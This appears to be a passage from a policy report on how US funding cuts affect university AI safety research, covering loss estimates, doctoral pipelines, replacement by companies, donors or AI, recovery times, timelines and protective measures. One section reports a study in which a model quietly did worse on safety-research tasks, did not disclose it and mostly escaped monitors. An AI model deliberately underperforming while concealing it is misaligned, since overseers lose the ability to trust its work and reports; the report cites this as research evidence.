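The low and high cases occur only if all four inputs are at their extremes together, which is improbable, so the true loss is likely to be well inside that range. A reasonable central guess is a loss of about 5 percent for each year that funding stays down.

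Changing one input at a time, with the others in the middle, shows which of them matters most:

| Input changed | Loss at its low value | Loss at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in research input | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Universities' share of output | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Response of output to input | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Share that nobody replaces | 3.0% | 6.8% |

The fall in research input affects the result most, and it should also be the first number to become clearer. If NSF's awards recover in 2027 as the effect of up-front payment fades, the low figure will be closer to the truth. If awards stay down while the budget is level, the money is going somewhere other than university laboratories.

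A 5 percent loss would be hard to notice, because the number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences grew by at least a third between 2025 and 2026, and growth at that rate would make up the loss in about two months. The world would lose a much smaller share of its safety papers than the United States. If American authors write 21 to 30 percent of the world's safety papers, the middle case removes between 1.1 and 1.6 percent of the world total, and less if people who have moved abroad do some of the missing American work.

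### Interpretability, evaluation and alignment training

The same cut would affect these three kinds of research differently, because universities do different amounts of each and other organisations have more reason to take over some kinds than others. The table keeps the earlier values for the fall in input and the response to it. The shares are mostly guesses, and the reasons for them follow.

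| Subject | Universities' share (low, middle, high) | Share not replaced (low, middle, high) | Loss (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2%, 5%, 19% |
| Evaluation | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.3%, 7%, 18% |
| Alignment training | 0.1, 0.35, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | under 0.1%, 3%, 12% |

Interpretability suits universities because a few students can do it on open-weight models with a modest number of chips. People are therefore the main cost, and a laboratory loses them when a grant ends. The September 2025 list places only 17 of its 122 interpretability staff at universities, but it assigns each organisation to a single subject and so counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers as interpretability staff. Lost work is fairly likely to be replaced, since AI companies and start-ups want to understand their own models and AI Forge pays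 universities for this work.

Evaluation has the largest loss in the middle case, although universities do less of it. Everyone on the list whose organisation specialises in evaluation works at METR (an American non-profit that tests AI models), Apollo Research or Britain's AI Security Institute. The list understates the role of universities, whose researchers publish many of the methods for making models misbehave. But the share of lost work that nobody replaces matters more than the universities' share of the field. A company can test its own model as thoroughly as an outsider can, but other people have less reason to believe the result. The government's testing centre has stopped publishing its reports, so METR and Apollo are the main candidates to fill a gap, and together they had 50 staff.

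The formula leaves out evaluators' need for access to models. If a company refused access to its newest model, even a fully funded university team could not evaluate it.

The loss is smallest in alignment training because companies already do so much of it. They have the computing power and a commercial reason to do it, since customers want models that follow instructions. But that incentive is limited, and economists have modelled AI development as a race in which each developer is tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which cites several of these models, examines how a developer could free computing power for safety research by serving its customers less or slowing its other research. In the paper's simulations, taking the computing power from customers early does almost as well as the best plan that also allows cuts to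 other research. Either way the company gives up something it values, so it is unlikely to increase its safety work just because a university has reduced its own.

### A separate calculation for students

The formula covers only current research. Students need a separate calculation because a smaller intake affects a department for as long as the missing students would have stayed.

Suppose a department takes in 100 doctoral students every year and each stays for 5.5 years, so that it has 550 students. If entry falls by 15 percent two years in a row, the intakes are 85 and then about 72. The department then has about 43 fewer students than before (15 from the first year and 28 from the second), a loss of 8 percent. If entry stays at 72, the loss grows by about 28 students each year until the last of the larger intakes has graduated.

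| Year | New students | Student body compared with its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | −3% |
| 2 | 72 | −8% |
| 4 | 72 | −18% |
| 7 and later | 72 | −28% |

If entry returned to 100 in the third year, the student body would stay 8 percent below its old path until the two small intakes left, and then recover.

The first of these falls, in new computer science doctoral students in 2025, was measured at the Computing Research Association's 63 departments. The second, in offers for autumn 2026, covers all subjects. Offers in computing may have fallen less, because its budget has been cut less than most, or more, because it relies more on foreign students. The calculation also assumes that entry would otherwise have stayed level and that nobody drops out.

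Total enrolment does not yet show the effect. At the same 63 departments, the number of computer science doctoral students rose 5 percent in 2025 to a record 10,056, while the number in computer science and neighbouring subjects combined fell slightly. One year's total is too noisy to test a predicted fall of 3 percent.

If the second fall did apply to computing, those 63 departments would admit about 470 fewer students in 2026 than in 2024. Nobody knows how many of those students would have gone into AI safety. If one in twenty would have, the field would have about 24 fewer new PhDs a year from around 2032. That is a small number compared with the thousands of people who now write safety papers, but it equals almost a quarter of the 105 people in American university safety groups.

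### Would others replace the loss?

The strongest objection to all these figures is that someone else will do the work. Companies are hiring, the founders of AI companies have become extremely rich and could fund research, and AI systems are starting to do research themselves. If others replace nearly all of the lost work, the loss is close to zero, whatever the other inputs are.

The objection often depends on counting the growth of companies' safety teams as replacement for university research, but those teams would probably have grown anyway. A company replaces that research only if it does more than it would have done had the universities kept their money. The same applies to AI tools, which would also have helped the researchers who lost their grants.

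A 15 percent cut to the American university groups would remove about 16 people. In headcount, company safety teams could make up that loss within months. The September 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Some of the new employees might be the same people, with better equipment and higher pay.

However, they would work on different subjects, and fewer people could read the results. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because it wanted to protect its commercial position. Several universities also published less, so competition doesn't fully explain the decline. Strauss and colleagues also found six company papers about how models influence people, for example through flattery or persuasion, compared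 with 16 from universities. Neither companies nor universities had studied whether people become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them. Companies have a conflict of interest on these subjects because the findings could reduce their sales or help someone sue them.

The longest American precedent is also discouraging. When the Pentagon cut funding for university research in the 1970s, industry hired many of the young scientists who left but did not replace the system that had trained them. Gross and colleagues found that the country's lead narrowed in the fields the Pentagon had supported.

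Donors could afford to replace the direct loss. A round guess for the cost of a doctoral student, including tuition and overheads, is $100,000 a year. At that rate, supporting the 24 missing safety students in each intake for 5.5 years would cost about $13 million. Open Philanthropy spent six times that amount on technical safety in 2021.

Much larger sums may follow. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public includes pledges by its seven co-founders to each give away 80 percent of their shares. Even a tiny part of that money could exceed everything NSF has spent specifically on AI safety.

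A pledge to give away shares does not commit money to AI safety, let alone to universities. If the founders did fund outside evaluators, the evaluators would rely on donors whose wealth depended on one of the companies they were testing. Donors can reduce this problem by giving through an independent body, as Open Philanthropy did when it paid for research that NSF's reviewers had chosen, but that approach relies on NSF, which is now in difficulty.

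Donors also cannot know in advance which of the 470 missing computing students would have become safety researchers, since many people find the subject partway through a degree. Supporting all of them would cost about $260 million for each intake. Private help in other fields has been far smaller. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the American Mathematical Society set up $1 million in emergency grants to keep mathematics programmes running after NSF cancellations.

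The most serious version of the objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, which could make the other inputs irrelevant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. If that growth continued, a company could soon do far more safety research than doctoral students could.

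The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers the company's research in general, not safety research in particular. Even if it is right, what it means for universities depends on whether AI replaces human researchers or makes them more productive. If AI replaces them, losing them does little harm to research. If people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, a researcher who directs ten AI agents is a bigger loss than one who works alone. For now the second possibility seems more realistic, since Anthropic's figure describes work that people supervise.

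*Automation Without Understanding* makes a similar argument about mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. It criticises universities for concluding they need fewer mathematicians because machines can do mathematics, and argues that someone must still understand the results when automation fails.

There is direct evidence that safety research needs such people. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items on the safety versions and about 16 percent on the others, and its output did not disclose that the safety work was worse. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

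The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. So the finding does not mean that AI systems generally sabotage safety research, and OpenAI may be able to fix the problem. But if a model did a quarter of a team's safety research and fell short by the same proportion, the team would get about 9 percent less research than it expected. That is more than the whole loss in the middle case of the estimate above, and the shortfall might go unnoticed.

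Together, these arguments justify moving the share of lost work that nobody replaces towards its low value for alignment training, and perhaps for interpretability. They are much weaker for evaluation, which loses value if only the developers, their donors or their models can do it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights every paper equally and gives the loss for a single year. A one-year estimate made in Germany in 1936 would have missed nearly all the damage the dismissals eventually did.

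The estimate also leaves out questions that researchers stop asking while publishing as much as before. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, measured this in economics. In early 2025, news reports listed words that American agencies were using to screen grants, such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Economists post drafts online before journals review them, so a change of subject shows up quickly. The team collected 28,081 drafts from January 2020 to June 2026 and compared universities that relied heavily on federal research money with those that relied on it less.

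After the list appeared, the share of papers using a flagged word to discuss gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. About half of this fall came from papers mainly about one of these subjects, so economists were changing their topics as well as their wording. The fall was similar among papers that acknowledged no federal money, which suggests self-censorship more than cancelled grants. The number of papers did not fall noticeably at the more dependent universities, and with no fall in output the formula would give a loss of zero.

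The effect is modest, and it was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university alone, without considering their co-authors' universities. Economics is also more openly political than most computer science. But computing researchers have changed direction too. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes GenderMag, a project that helps developers find where their software serves men better than women. NSF withdrew two of the project's grants in 2025, and other potential funding disappeared at about the same time. Some researchers had to choose new subjects to keep supporting their students and publishing.

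An AI safety group might stop studying how a government's own AI systems fail and turn to a politically safer topic. Its output, funding and number of students could all stay the same.

The total number of papers would barely change if researchers abandoned a small subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 3,307 papers on AI safety and ethics at four machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, and only 30 focused on race. If researchers abandoned that subject, the total would fall by less than 1 percent.

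## Which capacities return within a few years and which take a generation

The middle estimate of the loss, about 5 percent of American output, covers one year. The total loss depends on how long each part of research capacity takes to recover. A laboratory with money can regain computing time in weeks, but a country needs about 13 years to train a new supervisor and that supervisor's first graduate.

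### Equipment and money

Equipment is the easiest part to restore, because a laboratory can rent chips almost at once. Fellowships that train newcomers to AI safety already do this. MATS, which runs one in Berkeley and London, gives each fellow $2,000 of computing a week, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Anthropic's programme provides about $15,000 of computing a month per fellow. At MATS's rate, a year of computing costs $104,000, about as much as supporting a doctoral student.

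Bombed German departments took much longer to recover, but they were rebuilding in a ruined country. Access is the harder problem today, because a laboratory with any budget still needs the company's permission to study a company's unreleased model.

Grants can also return within one to three years. Past cuts to American programmes usually ended that soon, but the researchers who had depended on the funding did not recover. New money therefore restores research quickly only if a laboratory still has its students and staff.

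### A government testing body

A government can probably rebuild a testing body in two to four years, though this range is an estimate based on judgement. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has already hired people from short training programmes. Joseph Bloom, for example, has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, was a MATS fellow and now leads the institute's work on model transparency.

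To recover, the American testing centre would need a permanent director, more staff and working agreements with AI companies. Its reputation would take longer to rebuild. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its informal reporting to the White House has raised doubts about its independence. Outsiders would want to see it publish several reports, including some that embarrassed the government or a favoured company, before they trusted it again.

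### What a fellowship teaches and what a doctorate teaches

Short fellowships are the fastest way to train new people. MATS fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks, and more than 80 percent win funding for another 6 to 12 months. Since late 2021 the programme has taken 631 people, who have produced more than 220 papers. MATS says 75 percent of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

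In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 profiles of alumni of nine fellowships and estimated a similar share, with around 80 percent still working in AI safety. Clay judged by eye what counted as AI safety and included only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11 percent had gone on to another fellowship, so one programme was not always enough to get a job.

Neither figure measures what the fellowships themselves achieved. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS, and many of those who got in would probably have done well anyway. In the programme's 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited it with improving their research skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor, so much of the benefit came from becoming known to employers. MATS warns that successful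 alumni were more likely to respond.

In an earlier survey by MATS, 10 percent of alumni said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months.

In a few months, a fellow can learn the current tools, run experiments on a question the mentor helped choose, and write up the results. A fellow doesn't have time to spend two years on an idea that fails, recover, and find a better one, as doctoral students often do. Many doctoral students also teach, help write grant proposals and guide younger students. The median American computer science PhD took 5.7 years in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Even a fellow with the longest extension has had about 15 months.

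In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. They found that the hardest skill to develop was research taste, the ability to recognise which questions are worth pursuing.

Many people do both a doctorate and a fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, did a doctorate in machine learning and also attended the MATS fellowship. He says Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS. Johannes Treutlein went from a fellowship in 2022 to a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A fellowship can bring a trained scientist into AI safety in a summer, but universities still do much of the earlier training.

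### How long it takes to replace a supervisor

The slowest part of training is producing people who can train others. A computer science doctorate takes about 5.7 years. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), a study of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, found that the average time from doctorate to faculty post ranged from 1.3 years in computer systems to 2.3 years in interdisciplinary subjects. Even if a new professor takes on a student immediately, that student needs about another 5.7 years to finish.

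5.7 + 1.3 + 5.7 = 12.7 years

5.7 + 2.3 + 5.7 = 13.7 years

Someone who did not get a doctoral place in autumn 2025 would otherwise have seen their own first doctoral student graduate in 2038 or 2039. This estimate is a minimum because it leaves out people who never find a faculty post. China's missing generation of scientists was still visible in the ages of its published authors two decades after the country restored its university entrance examination.

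Once hired, new supervisors are good at training students. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) compared 250,838 supervisor-student pairs at 312 American universities. Students of early-career supervisors published slightly more, received more citations and were more likely to become professors. In mathematics and computing, their advantage over students of late-career supervisors in becoming professors disappeared once the analysis accounted for the students' earlier publications.

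In mathematics and computing, students of late-career supervisors also had 24 percent higher odds of later working independently with one of their supervisor's collaborators. Across all subjects, the strongest of these students produced more disruptive research, meaning work that changes the direction of a field. Students choose their supervisors, so the comparison does not prove that a supervisor's age caused these differences.

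A country that replaced its senior supervisors with young ones might lose contacts and some original work, but not much productivity. The United States is making it harder to recruit young supervisors. First grants have become scarcer, and computing departments have fewer assistant professors.

### Foreign applicants and confidence in independence

Computing relies on foreign applicants, who have to guess how both the current government and the next one will treat them, because a doctorate lasts longer than a presidential term. A president who welcomes them can change the rules in a day but cannot promise that the new rules will last the six years of a doctorate.

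The same uncertainty affects funding. Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ of Trump science cuts* (2026) reports that the White House proposed halving NSF's budget again for 2026–27, after Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before. Jonathan Cole, a former provost of Columbia University, said nobody trusted that such attempts would stop and that they were discouraging universities from hiring, but that there was "no brain drain yet". A reasonable guess is that a country's standing abroad takes five to fifteen years to recover, since Hungary's researchers still have to rebuild their European partnerships after a change of government.

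Researchers' confidence that the government will not punish unwelcome findings probably takes longest to return. They learn what is safe from what happened to their colleagues, and a new government's promises don't undo that. They need to see people publish unwelcome results and keep their grants, more than once and under more than one government. In the Soviet Union, Lysenko's allies held senior posts for years after the ban on genetics ended.

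| Capacity | Rough time to rebuild | Why | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and equipment | Months to 2 years | Laboratories can rent or buy it | Bombed German departments caught up by about 1961, in much worse conditions |
| Grants to existing laboratories | 1 to 3 years | Agencies can pay as soon as they have a budget | Cut American programmes usually recovered in under 3 years |
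| Short training programmes | 1 to 2 years | They need mentors and money, but no degree course | MATS has taken 631 people since 2021 |
| Government testing body | 2 to 4 years | It must hire staff and reach agreements with companies | Britain started its institute in 2023 |
| New PhDs | About 6 years | Length of a doctorate | China's 1977 entrants finished a first degree only around 1982 |
| Supervisors and their first graduates | 13 years or more | Two doctorates, one after the other | China's missing generation, still visible in the late 1990s |
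| Standing with foreign applicants | 5 to 15 years | Applicants commit for about 6 years | Hungary's lost European partnerships |
| Confidence in independence | A generation | Researchers remember what happened to colleagues | Soviet genetics after 1964 |

The times for new PhDs and supervisors rest on measured durations. Those for the testing body, foreign applicants and independence are judgements.

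### Is AI safety research an exception?

AI safety may recover faster than older sciences because people can enter it quickly. The number of safety papers has grown so fast since 2019 that most of the recent authors must have moved from related fields.

Some newcomers have done important work within months. Nina Panickssery attended MATS in summer 2023 and wrote a paper on steering a model by changing its internal calculations. The paper won an award at a leading conference in 2024. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, attended the same fellowship and then worked as a contractor for METR, evaluating GPT-4 before its release.

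Safety research methods also go out of date quickly. A student who missed the chance to learn interpretability in 2026 would have had to learn new techniques by 2032 anyway. In Soviet genetics, by contrast, students missed discoveries on which all later work depended. American computer science could preserve safety skills, as Soviet mathematics and engineering preserved skills for cybernetics.

But the people who switch to AI safety come largely from computing and related departments, so smaller doctoral cohorts there will eventually mean fewer people able to switch. Fellowships also cannot grow without supervisors. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and people MATS interviewed in 2025 said a shortage of senior researchers limited hiring even where organisations had money.

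AI may make this shortage worse. According to the same interviews, experienced engineers can spot and correct bad AI-written code, while junior ones often accept it. The interviewees expected their organisations to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose research directions and direct AI systems. If they are right, short fellowships are best at training people for the work that AI will take over first, and doctorates are better at developing the judgement that will remain scarce. The interviews cover only 23 people at organisations that MATS chose, and nobody has checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report held up.

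A young field can also be fragile if most of its specialists work in one place, as Argentina's computing specialists did in 1966. American AI safety research is spread across many more centres, but some of its specialties depend on a few people.

Newcomers can contribute to AI safety research sooner than to research in most other fields. The difference is much smaller in the time it takes to develop people who can lead and supervise that research, and there is no reason to think that AI safety researchers will regain confidence in the government faster than researchers in other fields.

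### How AI timelines change the cost of a delay

The same delay does much more harm if highly capable AI arrives soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

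Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI itself. Their own model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. The forecast relies heavily on this estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had put the chance of such a researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.

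Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave even later dates. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047.

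The panel's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's dates are therefore not directly comparable with a forecast about AI research alone.

Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

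Fast progress in a laboratory may take time to change the world outside it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no milestone a company reaches will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, people would still have years to study and correct AI systems after they become very capable.

If funding, visas and admissions return to normal in autumn 2029, the first autumn after the next presidential inauguration, new fellows could start contributing in 2030. The first full doctoral cohort would graduate around 2035, and the first students of those graduates would graduate in 2042 or 2043.

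If Lifland and colleagues are right, all of these people would arrive too late for the decisive period. The United States would have to rely on existing researchers, the computing power and models available to them, and their freedom to report what they find. The smaller doctoral intakes of 2025 and 2026 would matter mainly because doctoral students do research while they train. If Erdil's median is right, the new PhDs would have about five years to contribute, but their own students would come too late. By 2050 the country could have replaced even the supervisors.

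Lifland and colleagues, however, want companies to pause or slow development because they think the companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A long pause would make new PhDs valuable again by giving people more time to solve the problem.

A government or donor with limited money should protect existing research groups first, because keeping them together helps whichever forecast is right. Larger doctoral intakes help much more if the later forecasts are right. Doctoral admissions still deserve support, since the forecasts differ by more than two decades and nobody can fill a missing cohort afterwards.

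### Protective measures compared

Bridge grants, which pay salaries while a laboratory waits for its next grant, have some of the best evidence behind them. Tham and colleagues found that having a second grant protected medical laboratories from losing staff when one grant was late, and George Soros's small payments kept many Soviet scientists in research.

The money has to arrive quickly. An NIH grant typically takes 8 to 20 months from application to payment, and even delays of one to three months did harm. Speed matters especially for foreign staff. They were half as likely as Americans to drop out of US employment after a delay, but nearly all who did left the country, compared with about 30 percent of the Americans. At $100,000 a year per person, a fund could keep two students for three months for $50,000. But it can't support a laboratory indefinitely if the government cancels its grant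 and doesn't replace it.

With multi-year awards, laboratories wait for funding decisions less often, although even a three-year award covers only about half a doctorate. The evidence for these awards is indirect. Researchers who had recently won a grant suffered less when federal programmes were cut. Tham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that long-term security encourages inventors and scientists to take risks, but they caution that its application to science is unclear. Paying for several years at once leaves less money for new applicants, as NSF's 2026 figures show. The government can also cancel a multi-year award before it ends, as NSF did in 2025.

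Relocation posts move researchers away from a university under attack. They preserved much of the work of the German émigrés, but mostly for other countries. A post at another American university or a non-profit would keep the researcher's skills in the country, as happened when physicists left Berkeley over the loyalty oath. Relocation is also one of the few measures fast enough to help if highly capable AI arrives in 2027 or 2028. But a professor can move more easily than a whole laboratory, so the students may be left without a supervisor.

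A private endowment, a fund that spends only its investment income, could support research for decades without annual decisions by a government or a donor. The Stanford Internet Observatory had no endowment when its founding donations were running out. Permanently supporting the estimated 24 missing safety students in each intake would cost about $13 million a year, which would require an endowment of about $330 million if it spent 4 percent of its value annually. That is a large sum for a university department but not for the founders of a large AI company. An endowment would protect salaries but not foreign students' visas.

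There is little evidence that any of these measures protects researchers' willingness to ask unwelcome questions, although money that officials don't control should help. Legal guarantees address the problem directly but depend on enforcement. Congress's ban on changing indirect cost rates has worked so far. But court victories came too late or changed little for most dismissed Turkish academics, and the same could happen to American researchers who sue over cancelled grants.

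A law that only required the American testing centre to exist would not stop officials from keeping its results secret. The law would also need to set a deadline for publishing test results, protect the director from dismissal over their content, and let someone outside the administration sue if officials withheld the results.
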